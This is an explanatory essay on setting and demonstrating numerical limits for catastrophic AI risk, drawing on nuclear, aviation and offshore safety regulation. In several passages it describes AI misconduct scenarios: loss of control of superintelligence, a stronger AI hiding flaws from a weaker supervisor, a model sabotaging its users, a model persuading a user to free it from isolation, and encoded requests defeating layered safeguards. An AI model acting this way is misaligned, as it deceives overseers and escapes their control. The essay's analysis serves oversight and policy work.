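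(Simple division slightly understates the larger risks. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 25% over ten years is 2.8%, not 2.5%.)

In New Delhi, Russell gave a much bigger multiplier, saying that developers were off "by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He was drawing partly on engineers at AI companies who, he said, had told him privately that the risk was 60% or 70%. His multiplier comes from dividing risks of 10% to 50% by 1 in 100 million, as though the whole risk fell in the next year, so the smaller multiplier is sounder.

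All these inputs are personal judgements. In his December evidence, Russell said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from, and described one as its author's best guess given everything the author understood. He said it was very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific".

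The estimates do not all describe the same event either. Whitworth describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, which would include disasters that leave most people alive. Some estimates may also be conditional on further breakthroughs. Russell told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a 25% chance that the ideas needed for human-level AI would arrive before investors gave up. If a 10% estimate assumes that those ideas arrive, the overall risk is 2.5%, and the multiplier for a ten-year period drops from 1,000,000 to 250,000. Russell has also said that fears of extinction do not concern current systems, so "our AI systems" in his famous sentence must mean the ones that companies are trying to build. A regulator deciding about an existing model would need a different estimate.

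Still, the conclusion holds for a wide range of inputs. Even with the superforecasters' figure, AI's risk is thousands of times over the limit. To find the risk from AI acceptable, a person has to be very sure that it is no more than about one in a million over a century.

A critic can reply that Russell's method would put many speculative dangers thousands of times over the limit. People asked about an unfamiliar danger rarely give a number as small as one in a million, because intuition is not that precise, so the multiplier reflects ignorance as well as danger. Whether this is an objection depends on who bears the burden of proof. Where the maker must prove safety, as with medicines and aircraft, ignorance is a reason to refuse the product, and Russell's calculation illustrates that nobody has yet shown AI to be safe.

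### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called on AI companies themselves to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans. He named this probability the Compton constant. He told the Guardian that it was not enough for a company to say it felt good about its system. He thought that if several companies calculated the figure and agreed, governments would find the political will for common safety rules.

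Tegmark and three MIT students had just tried their own calculation, treating control as a contest in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. They measured how the supervisor's chance of winning fell as the gap in ability grew, and they allowed chains of supervisors, each a little stronger than the last. When the final system was 400 points stronger on the scale used to rate chess players, the supervising side won about 52% of debates but only about 10% of contests in which the stronger system hid a flaw in a computer program. Tegmark put the Compton constant for a race to superintelligence at over 90%. The win rates are measurements, but using them to estimate the Compton constant requires assumptions about how much a real loss of control would resemble a debate or a hidden flaw, and about how carelessly companies would behave.

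The name comes from a story about the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the weapon, worried that it might get hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse, in a reaction that would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, who oversaw much of the early research, described the episode to the novelist Pearl Buck in an interview that she published in 1959. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. (The Guardian's report of Tegmark's call gave one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

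Hans Bethe, the physicist who checked Teller's idea in 1942 and found that the reaction could not happen, denied in the 1970s that there had ever been such odds. The 1946 technical report by Teller and two colleagues supports Bethe, since it contains no probability. It finds that burning air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it at every temperature considered. The report nonetheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. Perhaps Buck misunderstood, or perhaps Compton was giving her a nontechnical estimate of the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

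In either version, the precedent is a poor fit for AI. Bethe could rule out the catastrophe because he had equations for the reaction, but nobody has equations for whether a machine will escape its makers' control. An AI company's constant would therefore be more like Hubinger's 10% estimate than Bethe's calculation. If Buck's version is right, though, Compton set his maximum acceptable risk before he saw the answer, a useful step that Tegmark's call leaves out.

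### Limits that inform a decision

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that governments should set a numerical limit on risk even though nobody can measure that risk, and should be careful how they use the limit. They call this limit a risk threshold and distinguish it from a capability threshold, which is an ability that triggers extra safety measures when a model acquires it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had capability thresholds in 2024, but none appeared to have a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm it would accept. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define them by capabilities instead of probabilities.

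Most industries apply a risk limit directly. The company estimates its risk, compares it with the limit, and if it is over, adds safety measures and estimates again. Regulators can also use a limit indirectly, to decide what rules to impose, and the company then has to follow the rules rather than meet the limit. Koessler and colleagues' main example of this is American nuclear regulation. NRC staff use the safety goals to judge whether a new general requirement for power plants is worth imposing, and a plant does not lose its licence for missing a goal. So although Russell cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for a hard limit, American nuclear regulation is the best precedent for using a limit indirectly.

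For AI, the indirect method would be to choose a risk limit, map the ways a model could lead to the harm, and find the ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a successful attack with a biological weapon, that 100 people a year try to make one, and that each has a 1 in a million chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 10,000. A model that raised each person's chance to 1 in 100,000 would bring the risk to the limit, so the capability threshold belongs just below that level of help. A developer whose model reached the threshold would need safeguards that stopped most of the 100 from using the model.

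If 1,000 people are attempting an attack rather than 100, the threshold should be ten times lower, and nobody knows the number of would-be attackers that accurately. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it. A company might also consider a risk estimate directly before a release, among other factors. Koessler and colleagues would give the limits more weight in decisions if the estimates became more reliable, which depends on the methods in the next section.

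They still think a limit is worth having. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot see an alarming estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. A limit also puts different risks on a common scale, so that companies do not guard heavily against a small biological risk and lightly against a large cyber one. It can outlast particular safety techniques because it specifies a result and leaves the means open. Thinking about probability at all would be an improvement, since companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a model could cause a disaster and neglected how likely that was.

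Koessler and colleagues worry that a strict rule would reward low estimates. A company that must show a figure below 1 in 100 million has a strong incentive to produce one. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Koessler and colleagues also point out that AI has good and bad uses, so somebody has to decide how much benefit justifies how much risk, how much safety should cost and how to treat uncertainty about the benefits and risks.

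Because those are questions about values, they think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits, although they encourage companies to experiment first. Regulators come under pressure too, and may loosen the nuclear limits that Russell wants to borrow for AI. In AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf describe how AI companies' demand for electricity is pushing governments to reconsider what risks are acceptable at nuclear plants, so that new ones can open sooner.

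British regulators allow for uncertain estimates by setting two limits on risk. They treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Honest estimates of the same danger from AI can differ a thousandfold, so the estimates for many models would fall within the middle band or extend beyond it. Developers would then have a duty to keep improving their safeguards, and nobody would have to claim to know whether a model was above or below a single limit. Critics of the method say that it is vague and stifles innovation.

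Russell wants something firmer. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compares Amodei's recent call to slow the pace of AI development to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and asks for a barrier that a developer may pass only after demonstrating the necessary safety properties. But when Handelsblatt asked him which rules he would impose, he proposed bans on particular behaviour, much like those he had put to senators in 2023, because "safe" is far harder to define for AI than for an aircraft. An official can enforce these bans without estimating any probability, and they work much as a capability threshold does. Russell is closer to Koessler and colleagues on what a regulator should do first than his figure of one in 100 million suggests.

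## How a developer could show that a limit is met

A limit on risk does little unless a developer can show that its system stays under it. Engineers in the older industries often calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of a system's parts. They also write arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For some software, they can prove mathematically that a program never does a certain thing. Researchers have tried to adapt all three methods to AI, with mixed results.

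### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers call the calculation probabilistic risk assessment, and they use two kinds of diagram for it. An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. A fault tree begins with a single failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. If two of these must happen together, the engineer joins them at an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If either would be enough, the engineer joins them at an OR gate and adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when both probabilities are small.

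Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps that run on one power supply. The supply fails 0.9% of the time and each pump fails 3% of the time, so both pumps fail together 0.09% of the time (0.03 × 0.03). The fault tree then gives the whole cooling system a failure rate of about 1%. If the containment building also fails in one such accident out of ten, the event tree gives one release of radioactivity in a million reactor-years:

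1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000.

The calculation also shows that the power supply causes about nine-tenths of the cooling failures, so the owner should buy a second power supply before a third pump.

Reactor designers worked without such numbers for decades. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they chose a set of accidents that a plant had to withstand, designed with wide margins and put several barriers between the fuel and the public. By the early 1970s, some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wanted a probability that they could compare with those of other disasters. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Saul Levine of the commission's staff directed a three-year, $3 million project to calculate one, which produced the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems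 in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees on a complex engineered system. The study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and its summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors to that from meteorites.

In 1977 the NRC responded to strong criticism of the calculations by appointing outside reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method. But according to the NRC's history, they called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of the summary, which left out how uncertain the probabilities were. They could not tell whether the figures were too high or too low, but they thought the study greatly understated its margins of error. The NRC accepted their findings in January 1979 and told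 its staff to use the method with caution.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as significant routes to a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. The NRC took up the method again.

The study had therefore been good at identifying what could go wrong but much worse at estimating how often it would. A contractor's report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that its error margins were 13 times too narrow. The contractor was probably right about the margins, but experience has not supported its view of the average. Commercial reactors worldwide have had about one meltdown per 4,000 to 7,000 reactor-years, three to five times the rate in the study's central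 estimate. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American plants and most of the meltdowns happened in plants of other designs.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose an AI company protects a model with three safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs a filter over the questions and runs another over the answers. Each safeguard fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million requests:

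0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three, such as a request written in a code that neither the model nor the filters recognise as dangerous. That shared cause occurs in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of requests. All three safeguards fail together for other reasons in less than one request in a million, so the total rate at which all three fail is about 1 in 1,000. This is a thousand times higher than if all their failures were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly lower the rate, but cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would lower it to about 1 in 10,000.

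Nuclear engineers learned to look for shared causes of failure. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled all but one of the site's thirteen emergency diesel generators. An assessment that treated the generators as independent would have put the probability of such a loss close to zero.

A shared fraction of a tenth may be too low for AI. A company may build its filters from the same model they protect, or train them on the same examples, so the safeguards are likely to have the same blind spots, which determined attackers look for. To estimate the shared fraction, a developer would need to have skilled attackers try to get past all the safeguards at once, because testing each one separately doesn't show how often they fail together.

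### Estimating the risk from AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the nuclear method is hard to apply to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. It can also fail in ways its designers never considered, so the paper compares assessing it to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that accidents can come from interactions between parts that are all working properly. It applies three methods for finding such accidents to an AI coding agent that a frontier developer uses internally, and identifies hazards that companies' current safety frameworks miss.

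Wisakanto and colleagues replace the parts list with a list of a system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the areas of life it could affect. An assessor traces how each item could lead to harm, working forwards from abilities and backwards from harms. The assessor then places each risk in a broad band, typically spanning a factor of ten, and records the reasons. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are hard to compare with a strict limit. If a harm requires four steps and the band for each step's probability spans a factor of ten, the highest estimate for the whole chain is 10,000 times the lowest.

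Cyberattacks are a better subject for actual numbers, because they happen constantly and some victims report them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each they estimated

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

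An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps, as at an AND gate. Because some steps tend to succeed together, the researchers asked how likely each step was to succeed once the previous one had. They first estimated the damage without AI, then asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task from a standard set of hacking tests. A computer simulation combined the answers by drawing values at random from each expert's range.

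Collecting expert answers was slow. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each gave about 50 estimates for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and revised them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

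In the models, the AI available in autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. It lowered expected damage in the other two, ransomware against large firms and top-level espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers but also tended to give narrower ranges than the data justified.

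The two kinds of expert could be compared directly on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened these differences, and in some cases the estimates of the total increase in risk were more than ten times apart. The human experts also disagreed with one another, and one of them gave a number three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently because he or she had overlooked that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see which estimates to dispute, which is hard when a company only calls a risk "low".

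Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a similar formula to compare the danger levels at which different AI companies promise extra safeguards. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. (Victims reported only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024.) They multiplied the harm from each model by a factor for how the company releases it, which is 1 for an ordinary online service and can be higher for published weights. They chose most of the remaining values themselves, for illustration. They also ignored the correlation between stages of an attack, though the example of the three safeguards shows that it can matter a great deal. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number.

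Even the best estimates, which are for a harm that occurs every day, can differ tenfold. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act nevertheless requires the makers of the most advanced models to carry out "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that there is no agreement on what the state of the art is.

### Safety cases

A probability is easier to judge alongside the reasoning that produced it. In a safety case, a developer sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objective defines "safe enough", such as keeping a risk under a given limit. The arguments are claims that together imply the developer has met the objective, and the evidence supports each claim.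 The scope is where the case applies, such as to one version of a model behind one set of safeguards. A reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise.

Britain relies on safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil and gas. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded after the night crew started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve. The disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case. Under regulations first made in 1992, no installation may operate until the regulator has accepted one. Inspectors had previously mainly checked whether a platform followed detailed rules, and an operator could follow them all without considering how a pump, a valve and a change of shift might together cause a fatal accident.

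Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, largely because its writers assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe. An AI developer that already thinks its model is harmless could easily make the same mistake. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe that they do.

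### A case about biological weapons

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a frontier model that anyone can use online. Its objective is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm even if someone tries to use it that way. Applied to biological weapons, such a case might contain these claims:

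| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have identified the stages that an attacker must complete | Reviews by outside biologists and security specialists | An attacker finds a route that nobody listed |
| At the hardest stages, people with the model do no better than people with ordinary sources | Tests on harmless stand-in tasks, and trials that compare the two groups | Testers fail to bring out the model's full ability |
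| Improvements expected in the next year will not change this | Forecasts, and tests with a margin for better scaffolding | A new technique improves the model faster than expected |
| People can reach the model only through the company's service | Security audits | Somebody steals the weights |

Companies already divide an attacker's work into stages. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a scheme with four: planning an attack, designing the agent, building it and testing it. An attacker has to complete all of them, so a developer would only need to show that the model gives no real help with one stage that attackers cannot get past in some other way. But different attackers get stuck at different stages. A trained biologist may need help only with a stage that a lone amateur would never reach, so the developer has to show this separately for each kind of attacker.

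A reviewer would look for a hidden gap in each row. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a checklist for this, which covers inability arguments about cyberattacks but applies just as well here. One item is circular reasoning, as when a company cites a test whose designers assumed from the start that AI could not do the task. Another is whether the company has considered at least one danger that the literature does not discuss.

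The gap between the evidence and the objective is harder to close. Test scores, expert reviews and forecasts can make an attack seem unlikely, but they do not produce a figure like 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues stress that their sketch is only an illustration. To support such a figure, a company would need a risk model linking test results to deaths. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* for combining safety cases with risk modeling, because writers of safety cases do not set out to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each is.

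The inability argument also fails once a model becomes able to help. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this argument a control safety case. Such a case brings back the problem that safeguards can fail together.

### Bengio's proposal and what companies have published

In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and more than twenty others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They proposed that developers of frontier models carry the burden of proof and show, through safety cases, that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Governments would set the limits, employ experts and outside auditors to check the cases, run their own tests and hold companies liable for safety claims that turned out to be false. They argued that people who disagree about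 how powerful AI will become can still support this design, because a company whose models stay weak will find it easy to show that they are safe.

The 16 companies that made promises at the Seoul summit that month also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are general policies for all their frontier models. Four had done so by the autumn. These policies rely mainly on capability thresholds. A safety case would also have to explain why staying below the thresholds makes a particular model safe enough.

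Of the twelve published policies that the research organisation METR had compared by 2025, nine included thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. The thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues find that Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, and that Anthropic dropped the cyberattack category from its policy in February 2026. A company can therefore claim to be as careful as its competitors without anyone being able to check.

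In October 2025, Anthropic published what is probably the closest thing to a public safety case, a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the people using it. The report gave the company's reasons for thinking the risk very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed it and published its disagreements. The model was already on sale, so its release did not depend on the report. Touzet and colleagues found that most published work estimated only what models can do, which contributes to risk, and not how likely or severe the harm would be.

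Experts in traditional safety engineering also have doubts about what the AI cases cover. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that these engineers start with a list of hazardous events, while AI researchers mostly start with a model's abilities, and that it is unclear which events a case for a frontier model should include.

### Mathematical proof

Russell and Tegmark would prefer guarantees to estimates. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. A reactor, for example, has to withstand certain accidents however unlikely they are.

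Mathematicians can give guarantees about software because a program is a mathematical object. In 2009 Australian researchers finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification says. The proof covers every possible input, and a computer checked each step. But it rests on assumptions about the hardware, and its description of the hardware left out tiny differences in timing. In 2018 other researchers showed that many processors leak secrets through these differences.

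Researchers have also proved properties of small neural networks. In 2017 a team based at Stanford University studied an experimental system for preventing collisions between drones. They proved, for example, that some of its networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. The difficulty of such proofs can rise exponentially with the size of the network, and a frontier model is many millions of times larger. It is also much harder to specify what a proof about a frontier model should establish, because no formula defines which answers are harmful.

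In 2023, Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested a way around the problem of size. Engineers could have the model write an ordinary program along with a proof that the program is safe, so they wouldn't need to prove anything about the huge model itself. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a short and simple program can check one. The checker would reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so nobody would have to trust the model. This works when the output is a program or a design, but not when it is something like advice to a lonely teenager.

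In 2024 Russell, Tegmark, Bengio and others described a general version called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a specification that says which outcomes are unacceptable, a mathematical model of the world that predicts what the system's actions will cause, and a verifier that checks that those actions stay within the specification. How much a proof achieves depends largely on the model of the world:

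| Property | What the proof must assume about the world |
|---|---|
| A program never changes files outside its own folder | That the processor works as described |
| A controller keeps the voltage on a power grid within set limits | That the equations for the grid are accurate and the sensors are working |
| An AI system never helps anyone to make a biological weapon | What every recipient knows, intends and can do with each answer |
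| An AI system never takes control away from people | How people and institutions would react to anything it might do |

Engineers can meet the conditions in the first row and often in the second. Nobody has equations for the last two rows. Even in the second row, a system can be deadly although the proof about it is correct. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX did what Boeing had designed it to do when a faulty sensor sent it a false reading, so a proof that the software matched its specification would have succeeded.

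The difficulty can be written as an inequality. If M stands for the assumptions behind a proof, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if M is true) + P(M is false).

Suppose a developer proves that, if its model of the system is right, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion, but reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The developer can then guarantee only that the risk is below about 1%, unless it can also show that such an omission would probably do no harm. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about calculations of the risk that particle accelerators would destroy the Earth. It applies equally to fault trees and safety cases. To show that a system meets Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, a developer would need to be almost that confident in its own reasoning.

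Proof is more promising for Russell's proposed bans than for his limit. A developer might prove that the software around a model blocks every attempt to copy the model or to reach outside computers. The proof would concern a small conventional program, and its main assumptions would be about hardware. It would not rule out an employee carrying the weights out on a disk.

### Harms without a record

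All of these methods need somebody to state what could go wrong, and calculations also need a probability for it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that regulators of AI can count on either. They cite the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. An AI-assisted attack that blacks out a continent is an example, since nobody knows how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell think AI also raises a deeper problem, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, where nobody has thought of some of the possible events. A risk assessment in effect gives such an event a probability of zero. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

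The Reactor Safety Study had the same problem on a smaller scale. It left sabotage out of its calculation for lack of a way to estimate how often people would try it. That was one gap in an analysis that covered a long list of mechanical failures, but deliberate misuse makes up much of what regulators fear from AI.

The probability assigned to an event that has never happened depends on the school of statistics, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Someone who defines probability as observed frequency may give the event a probability of zero. A Bayesian starts with an assumption, called a prior, and revises it as evidence arrives, so the answer is never zero. Under one standard prior, which treats every possible yearly rate as equally likely, the chance that the event occurs next year after n years without it is 1/(n + 2). Four years without a catastrophe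 then give a 1 in 6 chance of one next year, and a hundred years give about 1 in 100. With so few years of data, the result comes almost entirely from the prior. The probability also depends on whether the event is defined per conversation or per year. A harm that occurs in one conversation in a billion would happen about 365 times a year at a billion conversations a day.

Supporters of a strict burden of proof can accept all of this and still reach the opposite conclusion to the sceptics. They can argue that if the law requires a developer to show that a risk is below a limit, and nobody can say how large the risk is, the developer has not met the requirement. On this view the product is not ready and the developer should not get permission, just as the maker of thalidomide did not.

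Carpenter and Ezell warn that imagining a catastrophe, even the end of the world, does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule, and that anyone who imagines the worst case should also consider how people would probably respond to it. Critics can add that the benefits are uncertain too. Nobody can measure the chance that a forbidden model would have found a cure for a common cancer, so a rule against unmeasurable risks would itself create an unmeasurable risk of losing such a cure. Someone can always imagine another harm from a new technology, so a developer could never finish proving its case.

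The point about benefits is weaker when the harm is irreversible, because a government can lift a ban later but cannot undo an extinction. Still, people who die waiting for a treatment lose just as much. The complaint that no developer could succeed is mistaken for models with modest abilities. If a model cannot explain a laboratory procedure to a novice, its developer does not need to estimate the probability of every way of misusing that procedure. As the *Science* article argues, the demand for proof grows with what a system can do, so it would mostly stop the systems that its supporters worry about.

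When a regulator cannot reliably estimate how likely an AI system is to fail, it could instead limit the harm a failure could cause. A model that can only recommend settings for one factory's machines can do little more damage than destroy the factory, however likely it is to fail. Aviation has a natural limit of this kind, because a crash kills at most the people on the aircraft and those beneath it. A developer could ask for permission to run a powerful model for a few vetted users on an isolated computer with no internet access, and would have to show that the isolation works. Isolation is closer to what engineers know how to test, but this approach would not cover a model that persuades one of its users to let it out, or one that millions of people can reach online.

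## Peer inspection and learning from accidents

Approval, certification and risk limits are used to decide whether a product is safe enough to use, but much of the safety of reactors and airliners comes from what people learn afterwards. Nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. In aviation, independent investigators study each accident and pilots report their near misses. These practices are attractive for AI because they don't require a regulator to know in advance what will go wrong.

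### Three Mile Island and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened correctly to release pressure but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Because of other misleading readings, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

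Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. The reactor was running at low power and they noticed within half an hour, so the incident did no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged his managers to warn other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

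The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole American nuclear industry. Public support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion article by Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath. Companies that had done nothing wrong could lose their plants because another company had run its plant badly. In December 1979 the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a commercial reactor in the country joined.

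Roughly every two years, an INPO team of fifteen to twenty people spends about two weeks at each plant. Some are INPO staff, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other power companies. They watch the control room, follow maintenance crews and interview workers, and they compare what they see with the industry's best practice rather than the NRC's legal minimum. They report to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses from every plant and circulates the lessons, which nobody did with the valve at Davis-Besse.

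INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. But chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, the industry's insurer charges more for plants with poor grades, and the NRC can read the reports. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. Early in 1988 INPO's president sent the owner a scathing letter about its recovery plans, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's private criticism seems to have needed the NRC's order behind it to affect the company's leadership.

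American reactors produced less than 60% of their possible output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s, and none has melted down since 1979. Not all of this improvement is due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same years and stronger companies bought weaker plants. INPO's reviewers also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant many times.

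The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reviews confidential, on the theory that workers speak more freely if their comments won't be made public. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group that had requested them.

### Victor's case for an AI version

In September 2026, David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies build something similar to INPO. He disclosed in the article that he sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

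Victor argues that people use the word "regulation" for two jobs, learning about new risks and imposing binding rules with penalties. In nuclear power, INPO does the learning and the NRC imposes the rules. He thinks AI companies that ask for regulation mostly want the learning. He also thinks an industry has to supply the reviewers for it, because a review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than none. He doubts that AI companies would lend their best engineers, as power companies do, since each would fear losing staff and secrets. He would instead hire engineers permanently, at good salaries. The consortium would start with the few big companies working in the United States and expand from there.

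In a KPBS radio interview later that month, *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor acknowledged that INPO's reviewers look at how people operate existing technology, while some of the danger from AI comes from inventing it. For that danger he would look to other industries, such as genetic engineering, where a careless experiment can escape from the laboratory.

Victor also said that almost every successful case of self-regulation had a government ready to impose something worse. American power companies, for example, organised to keep the grid reliable after a huge blackout in the north-east because they feared stricter rules. Victor thinks the lack of a credible threat from Washington may be AI's biggest problem. The grid's history supports an even stronger claim about the need for government, because the companies' standards stayed voluntary until Congress made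 them binding after another blackout, in 2003.

Victor described the nuclear companies after Three Mile Island as hostages of each other, a phrase that the political scientist Joseph Rees used as the title of his 1994 history of INPO. Bhardwaj applies it to the leading AI companies, but it fits them less well. In 1979 most American power companies were local monopolies, so they gave little away by showing each other how to run a control room. AI companies compete for the same customers, and the details that would help a rival avoid an accident may also help it build a better model. A customer alarmed by an accident at OpenAI can also switch to Anthropic, so Anthropic may gain from the accident. The AI companies become hostages of each other only if the public or the government reacts against all of them at once.

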